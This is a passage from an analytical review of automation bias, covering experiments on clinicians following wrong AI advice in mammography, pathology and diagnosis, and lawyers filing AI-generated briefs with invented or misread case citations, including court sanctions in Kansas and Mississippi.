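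The drop is small, however, and the researchers did not report it as statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven because participants made their first judgments on single images and their last ones on whole examinations, after seeing every view. The extra views may explain part of the overall improvement and may also have hidden some of the harm from wrong verdicts.

### The best-known experiment

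Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported the most cited result in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

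| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left-hand column shows the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, which people often mistake for their normal accuracy. The experiment had no unaided readings, so it can't show how much of each group's drop came from losing correct advice and how much from being misled by wrong advice. If the very experienced group would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly alone, the first would account for about 17 points of their 37-point drop and the second for 20. Wrong suggestions almost certainly did some harm, because it is hard to believe that even inexperienced radiologists would have been right only a fifth of the time without them.

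More recent work suggests that radiologists resist wrong advice more often than these figures imply. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When they saw it after giving their own rating, they changed a correct rating to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%). The first figure may overstate the AI's influence, because they might have given some of those 65 ratings anyway.

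### Results with an unaided baseline

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) measured how clinicians performed without AI. They also tested a systematically biased AI, one whose mistakes follow a pattern. The Hospitalist reports that they randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as did those in the group's later study of abstention.

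Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, their accuracy was 73% on these, 75.9% with the ordinary AI and 61.7% with the biased one. Adding explanations to the biased AI raised accuracy to 63.9%, but that difference could be due to chance. The biased AI did harm, since it left clinicians 11 points less accurate than they were alone. The ordinary AI improved accuracy by only three points, so by the formula above, a hospital's clinicians would be less accurate with AI than without it if more than about one prediction in five were biased.

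An AI can mislead clinicians by flagging nothing as well as by showing them a wrong prediction. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action*, using real mistakes made by a commercial product. Ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with the AI's marks and suspicion scores. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set and raised false alarms on 14 normal mammograms.

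| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Normal mammograms the AI flagged | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The readers missed far more of the cancers that the AI had also missed. These are omission errors. With a detection rate of 39%, 73 of the 100 errors in the sorting example would go undetected instead of 44, even if the score ranked cases well.

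More surprisingly, readers did better with AI than without it on the normal mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged. These images must have looked suspicious to people too, since the median reader had cleared only 21% of them alone. The AI's suspicion scores may have reassured readers. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three areas of a normal mammogram with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it.

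Another possible explanation is that the readers simply became less willing to call women back in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would show whether this accounts for part of the result.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes and concluded that the readers searched less when the AI had missed a cancer. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. But the change, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

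### When experts revise their own estimates

Many clinical judgments are estimates, and advice can shift an estimate without replacing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images with an AI's estimate at least two weeks later. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images and no time limit for the rest.

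The researchers measured how far each expert moved from their first estimate toward the AI's:

Reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here I is the expert's first estimate, A is the AI's estimate, and F is the expert's final estimate. A value of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The average was 0.51. At that rate, an expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would settle on about 30%.

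Moving halfway is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either one. The experts' estimates did improve, with their average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. The results were worse for judging whether a sample contains enough tumor cells. The researchers used a minimum of 25%, which one type of DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, which corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 right ones wrong.

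The paper's headline figure, an automation bias rate of 7%, is the 38 spoiled estimates as a share of all 560, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among correct estimates that were followed by a wrong AI prediction. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% fits the range of 6% to 11% in the earlier review by Goddard and colleagues. The 34% in the Milan experiment is much higher largely because it counts only cases with altered advice. As a share of all readings where the advice came second, it would be about 10%.

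The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, so some estimates near 25% would have crossed that threshold without any advice. The reliance score may also overstate the AI's influence. The AI's estimate and an expert's second estimate both tend toward the true value, so an expert whose first estimate was far off would probably have moved closer to the AI's figure even without seeing it. A second unaided round would have shown how much of the change the advice caused.

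### A chatbot trial and what it compared

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would catch a chatbot's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

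For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, as listed on MedPath, describes these as subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians who did not know which group the doctor was in graded each answer on its diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

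| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, doctors given flawed AI advice scored 14 points lower on reasoning than doctors given error-free AI advice. Qazi and colleagues concluded that wrong recommendations degrade doctors' performance by inducing automation bias. But because the control group also had AI advice, the trial can't show whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better with no AI.

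If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, a rough calculation puts the second group's score on the three flawed cases at about 62%, 23 points below the control group. Whether that gap reflects harm depends on what these doctors would have scored alone, and that baseline is missing.

Two other trials suggest very different answers. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, found that doctors with a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If Qazi's doctors would also have scored about 43% alone, even the flawed advice left them better off than no advice, and the whole gap is lost help. In a trial cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors without GPT-4 scored 74%, almost as high as those who had it. With that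 baseline, about 11 points of the 23-point gap would be lost help and 12 would be harm. The trials may have used cases of different difficulty, so neither baseline can be assumed to apply to Qazi's doctors.

Unlike the Qazi trial, the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues included a comparison without AI. Its results with ordinary and biased AI differed by 14 points. About three of those points came from losing the help that the ordinary AI gave, and 11 were harm from the biased AI. This makes harm plausible in the Qazi trial too, but chatbot advice may help doctors by much more than three points, in which case less of that trial's gap would be harm.

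In a 2026 reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised another objection, that wrong information damages reasoning whatever its source. A doctor may also reach the wrong diagnosis after reading a mistaken referral letter, which is not automation bias. Adding an unaided group would not answer this objection, since it would show only that the advice did harm, not that doctors deferred to it because it came from a machine.

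To settle both questions, a trial would need four groups working on the same cases. One would get no advice, one correct AI advice, one wrong AI advice, and one the same wrong advice attributed to a human colleague. The difference between the groups with wrong AI advice and no advice would measure the harm. If doctors followed the wrong advice equally often whether it was attributed to an AI or a colleague, Zwaan and colleagues would be right that the problem is wrong information in general. The researchers could also record whether doctors with AI advice looked up less for themselves, which would be a sign of automation bias.

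If doctors defer to AI in particular, it makes sense for hospitals to teach them about its weaknesses. If confident mistakes from any source mislead them equally, they need better habits for checking all information. Either way, the patient receives the wrong diagnosis, and one faulty AI can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors.

### Experience, training and time pressure

Less experienced clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice in most of these experiments. The results of three further studies are consistent with this. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a study of nine people who looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested 21 clinicians on written cases of children with possible autism. The third, *The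 Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, involved radiology residents.

| Study | Result when the AI was wrong | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings | 20% | 46% |
| AuntMinnieEurope (Milan) | Wrong advice followed when shown first | 42% | 30% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Drop from unaided accuracy | 10 points | 4 points |
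| Brain artery study | Drop in scans rated normal after a false alarm | 40 points | 0 points |
| Leroy and colleagues | Correct diagnoses | 0% | 67% |

The result in the last row is the most dramatic and the least reliable, since it rests on only about ten decisions.

Experienced clinicians might do better because they resist the AI's advice or because they know more. The brain artery study best separates these explanations. In cases where the AI would later raise a false alarm, the least and most experienced readers each rated 19 of 30 readings normal without AI. With the AI, the least experienced rated seven of 30 normal, while the most experienced still rated 19 normal. The two groups did equally well without AI, so the difference lies in how they responded to its advice. With 30 readings in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

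Practice at the specific task may matter more than years in the profession. Misleading risk estimates had little effect on the radiology residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. On cancers, wrong estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of residents early in their training but did not reduce that of advanced residents. However, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found no significant difference in errors by experience with either mammograms or AI.

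Experience also seems to protect better against false alarms than against missed findings. The most experienced readers in the brain artery study ignored the AI's false alarms, but the screening readers in Taib's study, most of them with many years of practice, missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them. An expert can examine an area the AI marks and dismiss it, but has no mark to check when the AI misses something. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies were small and covered different tasks, and because visible AI suggestions often misled the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

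There is less evidence on training. All the doctors in the Qazi trial had taken the 20-hour course, and the gap still appeared. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course made the gap smaller.

In the pathology experiment, time pressure raised the average reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54. In each condition, 19 of 280 estimates were spoiled, but the average error of those estimates was 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. With so few spoiled estimates, that difference could easily be chance. Time pressure also made the experts less accurate on their own, and the AI made up for much of this, so relying on it more when rushed was partly reasonable.

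Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. They also note that a ten-second countdown is artificial, since the pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases they have to finish. Caseload pressure is closer to the conditions in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

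### From experiments to clinical practice

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a tool in regular use should be. The error rate was 30% in the Milan study and the main part of Dratsch's study, 43% in the radiography study, 47% in Taib's study, and 50% for the doctors who received flawed advice in the Qazi trial. Researchers set the error rate high because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough mistakes. The number of wrong decisions in these experiments therefore doesn't indicate how many to expect in practice. If clinicians follow 36% of wrong advice, an AI with a 30% error rate would lead to 108 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, compared with about seven for an AI with a 2% error rate.

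The share of wrong advice that clinicians follow may also change, probably for the worse. Frequent errors make people more cautious. In the radiography study, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after only three examinations. Clinicians who see an error once a month have less reason to be suspicious and may miss a larger share of errors, just as radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. Even so, the total number of wrong decisions should be far lower than in the experiments.

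Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. A researcher who alters advice at random will produce some errors on easy cases, where a clinician should notice them. An AI's own mistakes may fall on cases that are also hard for people, as the false alarms did in Taib's study, or on cases that people find easy, as in the radiography study, and human review can help most with these easy cases.

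Written cases leave out much of what protects patients, because participants who doubt a diagnosis cannot examine the patient again, order another test or wait a day. Participants also know that no patient will suffer from their answer, which may make them less careful. Over 40% of the participants in the radiography study used a mobile phone. But people who know they are in a study may be more alert than at the end of a long shift.

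Evidence from routine care is limited, and some of it points to underreliance. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women in breast screening, radiologists discussed every mammogram that either a radiologist or the AI had flagged, then decided whether to call the woman back. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they called back 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Among the women called back, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist and 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer. That is about five cancers found per 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone, and ten per 1,000 flagged only by the AI.

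These figures suggest, but don't prove, that the radiologists discounted the AI too much. The radiologists called back few of the women the AI flagged, but they may have correctly picked out the ones who had cancer. Only follow-up of the women they did not call back can show how many cancers they dismissed.

Radiologists who use AI every day describe themselves as skeptical of it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who use software to detect bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, while about half said they trusted it when it agreed with them. These are self-reports, and they cover only disagreements the radiologist noticed, so they leave out cases where a radiologist overlooks a small bleed because the software did not flag it.

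Trials with real patients show that average performance can still improve. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which software marked possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. That is a large benefit, but the overall rate doesn't show whether doctors became more likely to miss growths that the software failed to mark. The US hospital data from Ambinder and colleagues can't answer this question for mammography either, because the data include no unaided readings of the same images.

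## How lawyers check AI research and drafts, and what they miss

Lawyers can check an AI's work more easily than clinicians can. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading can often do little more than look at the same scan again, while a lawyer who doubts a citation can look up the case. The search takes seconds, but it shows only whether the case exists, and many of AI's mistakes in legal work involve real cases.

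### Five kinds of error

Legal argument in the United States relies heavily on earlier court decisions. A lawyer states a point of law and cites a decision that supports it, often with a quotation. AI can get any part of this wrong. The table lists these errors roughly from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Error | What exposes it | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Looking up the citation | Seconds, and software can do it for a whole brief |
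| False quotation from a real case | Searching the opinion for the quoted words | A minute or so per quotation |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the relevant part of the opinion | Often many minutes per case |
| Overruled authority | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did to a decision | Quick if the citator flags the case, slow if it doesn't |
| Relevant authority left out | Doing the research again | Hours, with no clear point at which to stop |

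Free tools can now find invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes software from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with the more than 18 million citations in its collection and flags those it can't find. Lawyers have to check citations against a source other than the AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

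Searching an opinion for quoted words exposes a false quotation, but it can miss real language taken out of context. In an example from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Westlaw research tool produced the claim that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The cited opinion contains that language, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

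A citator can also miss reliance on overruled law. In another of their examples, a LexisNexis tool described a standard for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The decision it cited was real, no court had overruled it, and the citator showed a positive symbol beside it. The outdated rule came from that decision's description of an older case. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the lawyer had nothing to look up. This may be because the software hid citations that carried a warning.

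Checking every citation in a draft won't reveal omission errors, such as a missing authority or a missing argument. Hicks reports that when the legal AI company Harvey recently tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these errors.

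Some errors take longer to find than others, which affects which ones survive a review. Suppose an AI-drafted brief cites 40 cases, of which two don't exist and four are real but don't support the point they're cited for. Looking up a citation takes one minute, and reading enough of an opinion to judge it takes 15. A lawyer can look up every citation in 40 minutes and find both invented cases, but reading the other 38 would take another nine and a half hours. A lawyer with three hours in total could read only nine of them, and nine chosen at random would include about one of the four bad ones. The brief would then reach the court with no invented cases but about three real ones that don't support the point.

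### How a real citation can mislead

A citation works a little like a confidence score. A sentence looks safe when the link opens, the court's name is right and the citator shows no warning, but the cited decision may still not support the sentence. Magesh and colleagues argue that such unsupported citations may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free", which they considered true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents.

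In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer corrected the visible errors in a brief but left false statements of law in place. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, false quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version the next day. The judge found that the corrected version removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. It still cited one decision, about the use of company funds for personal benefit, for a general principle about fiduciaries' financial interests that the decision does not contain.

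According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led its internal AI training. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and he filed the brief without rechecking the citations. The court fined him $2,500. It did not hold the firm jointly responsible, because the firm had a review policy and had trained more than 200 employees before the filing.

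The claim that real-looking citations reduce scrutiny is still an inference, because court orders record what lawyers failed to do, and a rushed lawyer might have skipped the reading however real the citations looked. An eye-tracking study like the one with pharmacists could show whether lawyers spend less time on a statement when a working link follows it.

### Tests of legal research tools

In the best-known test of commercial legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues examined three products between March and May 2024. All three used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of legal documents and then gives the results to a language model to write the answer. This should reduce invented cases because the model is given real ones. The vendors had promised much more, and one Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

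The researchers put together 202 questions, registered them in advance and graded the answers by hand. They wrote or adapted 162 and took the other 40 word for word from existing question sets. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or had no sources. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

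| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often gave no usable answer. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or badly sourced. The Westlaw tool's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more statements that can be wrong, and each one takes time to check.

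The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor searching contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI. For example, a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" led it to a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea with a similar name. A lawyer who opens a source like that may see the problem quickly. In the Westlaw tool, faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of hallucinated answers, often after the tool had found relevant cases. Several of its summaries stated the opposite of what the court had decided. A lawyer can catch that only by reading the opinion closely enough to work out who won and why.

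These rates don't show how often the tools misled lawyers in ordinary work, because the questions were deliberately hard and more than a third concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts. Magesh and colleagues say they were testing whether the vendors had solved the problem, and the results show that the vendors had not. The figures are also old. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and the models behind such products have improved greatly since. Yet people still use the figures to describe current tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), for example, cites the 17% to 33% range from the study's 2025 journal version as the rate at which such systems hallucinate.

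Newer evidence suggests that most of the remaining errors take longer to check. In Harvey's test, some AI-written briefs relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, and Hicks notes that the cases were real. In Demir's 2026 experiment, which also used real cases, models often picked a plausible but wrong holding when the correct one was missing. Neither gives an error rate for the research products lawyers buy.

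Those products still appear in court decisions about AI errors. In April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### Law students working with AI

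Testing an AI tool on its own doesn't show how well people work with it. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues measured this in a randomized trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a research tool that retrieves legal sources), o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model), or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of their work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

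Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as those who worked without AI, while those who used o1-preview handed in somewhat more. A tool connected to legal sources, as Vincent AI is, can therefore save a lot of time without adding invented material to the finished work. Both tools are now well out of date, and the students were not practicing lawyers with clients and filing deadlines.

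The trial measured errors in the finished work, not the share of AI errors that students caught. If a student hands in a memo with no invented cases, the AI may have produced none, or it may have produced five that the student found and removed. To tell which happened, researchers would have to give lawyers drafts with known errors, as Taib and colleagues did when they chose mammograms that an AI had misread. Including all five kinds of error would show whether lawyers catch invented cases but miss cases the AI misread, as the effort needed to check each kind suggests. A group that did the same research without AI would provide a baseline.

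### Court decisions about AI errors

The largest record of lawyers' failures comes from court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, which Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may record only a warning, and the database can't include errors that nobody noticed.

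Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves. Hicks reports that more than 800 worldwide involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill counted the US entries in October and found that 587 of 1,492, or 39%, involved lawyers. Four of the US entries involving lawyers were from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine months or so of 2026. The 2023 and 2024 figures may be low partly because Charlotin hadn't started collecting cases yet.

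The growth seems to have stopped. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (spring 2026), Charlotin described a plateau of about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Newer figures show a decline from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 so far in the fourth quarter, which at the same pace would bring the quarter's total to about 200 by the end of December.

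The counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November, more than the 117 recorded for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions must have been older decisions. Late additions could shrink the decline from the second quarter to the third, but they are unlikely to restore the rapid growth of 2025.

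Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem overall. Rising AI use makes his explanation more plausible. Stanford researchers whose work Brinsa describes estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints written with AI help in one California county rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If use is growing while recorded cases fall, the number of obvious errors per filing has probably fallen even faster. The rate of misread cases may not have fallen as much, since courts notice those less easily.

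Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to December 2025, lists invented citations as the most common type of error in the database, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations also frequent. These errors are also ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to find, so the ranking may not match how often AI makes each kind.

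The database also can't show which tools are safest. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a named tool in only 117. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear more often only because more lawyers use it. Among attorneys who used AI in the Texas survey described earlier, twice as many used ChatGPT as used the leading specialist product.

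### Five lawyers and one brief in Kansas

Several lawyers usually sign a court filing, and a patent case in Kansas shows how all of them can fail to check it carefully. Lexos, a company with patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website, had sued the retailer Overstock. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had left out part of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Lexos's lawyers needed decisions in which courts had found that such a mistake was no reason to exclude an expert.

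The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2026) traces what each of the five lawyers did before the deadline in July 2025:

1. The main drafter, a Texas lawyer with a one-person practice, used AI for research and drafting. He said that he had meant to verify the citations, but that two close relatives were seriously ill at the time.
2. A second lawyer drafted parts of a related brief, into which some of the same false quotations were copied.
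3. A third worked on the response to a different motion.
4. The lead lawyer, who had taken over after his partner's death, did not look at either brief before filing.
5. The local lawyer in Kansas received the drafts on the day they were due. He read both in full but checked no citations because, as he put it, none of them "drew [his] attention". He relied on the drafters for their accuracy.

The local lawyer's explanation is the most revealing because he did read the briefs. He decided whether to check a citation by how it looked, and AI-written citations look normal. Each lawyer could also assume that another had checked the citations. More signatures on a brief don't help much if everyone relies on the same person to check it.

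The judge reviewed 11 decisions cited in the brief about the expert, and ten were real. Looking up the citations would have exposed an invented case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, and a real case with the wrong citation. Searching the opinions for the quoted words would have exposed false quotations attributed to seven more. The last two cases were real and the brief did not quote them, so only reading them would have shown that they didn't support the argument.

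Some of the real cases the brief cited hurt Lexos's position. The brief quoted a federal appeals court as saying that an expert's wrong reading of a patent was not enough to exclude the testimony. The quotation was false, and the court had actually upheld the exclusion of expert testimony that relied on a wrong reading. A lawyer who opened the decision to check the quotation could have discovered that the case helped the other side.

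Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table attached to their reply. The judge ruled that all five of Lexos's lawyers had broken the rule requiring a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing a filing. She released the second lawyer from further sanctions and sanctioned the other four according to their roles.

### Invented cases on both sides in Mississippi

Opposing lawyers can miss each other's invented citations, even though they have a strong reason to check them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, the city's lawyers cited four invented cases in two briefs, and Withers's lawyers cited two in their response to one of those briefs. Neither side seems to have noticed the other's invented cases. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi (2025) ordered all four lawyers to explain themselves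 after it could not find the cases.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026) describes where the check by each lawyer broke down.

| Lawyer | Part in the filing | Where the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Withers's lead lawyer, from Louisiana | Drafted the brief with an AI program | Did not verify the cases |
| Withers's local lawyer | Discussed the draft's substance with the lead lawyer | Did not review the citations or know about the AI |
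| The city's lead lawyer, from Texas | Used an AI research tool and drafted both briefs | Ignored her firm's rule that lawyers must verify AI output |
| The city's local lawyer | Had allowed his signature on earlier filings without reading them | Did not read the briefs even after automatic notice of the filing |

The city's lead lawyer told the court that her research tool covered the places where her firm usually practiced, which did not include Mississippi. She later said it was supposed to cover the whole region, but the judge did not believe her. The tool was a poor choice for the case, but its polished answers did not show this.

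She also argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were invented. She may have been right, but the judge gave her no credit for it and quoted an Alabama court that had called the same outcome "a stroke of pure luck". Expertise can help a reviewer notice wrong law, but an experienced lawyer who reads a correct statement of familiar law has little reason to look up the case cited for it, and so may miss that the case is invented.

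The errors were not hard to find once someone checked. After the court's order, Withers's local lawyer had every citation in her side's filings reviewed. The review found a false quotation and other misstatements of law, and one of the invented cases turned up in a second filing. The same review before filing would have been far less trouble than the penalties that followed. The judge canceled the March 2026 trial date, barred both lead lawyers from appearing in her district for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. She removed both local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each.

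The Louisiana lawyer apologized at a hearing in January 2026, but in March she filed two documents in a bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. Scientific American describes a similar case in Alabama, where a lawyer promised not to cite invented cases again and then did so in the next sentence.

Courts disagree about how much to expect of a local lawyer who signs a colleague's brief. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania fined the New York lawyer who had drafted a brief with false citations, but not her local co-counsel. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault and fined two of them $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge did not fine the third, the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility. The Kansas lawyer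 had also received his drafts on the day they were due, but the court there sanctioned him.

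## Why these failures go unnoticed

An opponent or a judge discovered the invented citations in Kansas and Mississippi by looking them up, but nobody in a similar role checks most AI output. A hospital or law firm usually learns of an AI error only when someone returns to the case, and staff have the least reason to return to cases where they accepted the AI's output with little or no review.

### Errors in accepted cases

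Verification bias arises when people check only some of an AI's results and judge the AI by those alone. In the earlier sorting example, an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the staff check 200 cases and catch 80% of the errors in them. If the organization counts only the errors its staff catch, a less useful confidence score makes the AI look more accurate, because fewer of its errors are among the cases staff check.

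| How the cases are chosen | Errors caught | Escaped errors | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score ranks well | 56 | 44 | 94.4% | 90% |
| At random | 16 | 84 | 98.4% | 90% |
| Score ranks errors as safe | 8 | 92 | 99.2% | 90% |

A manager who compared three AI tools on these figures would choose the one with the worst score. Random selection at least allows a correction, because 16 errors found in 200 random cases suggest about 80 in all 1,000. That estimate is below the actual total of 100 only because reviewers miss some of the errors in the cases they check.

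In some medical workflows, nobody checks the cases that software clears, so the diseases it misses go unnoticed. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested a workflow in which software clears some eye images and a specialist reads only the rest. Sensitivity fell significantly for two of the three diseases. The study could measure this loss because it had a reference answer for every image, but a clinic using the same workflow would have none for the images the software cleared.

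A few unchecked patients can change a result considerably. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* describes software that flagged all 25 patients whose diabetic eye disease was serious enough to refer. But 33 patients never had a complete reference examination, and the software had cleared 15 of them. If three of those 15 had disease that serious, the software's sensitivity would be 89.3% instead of 100%.

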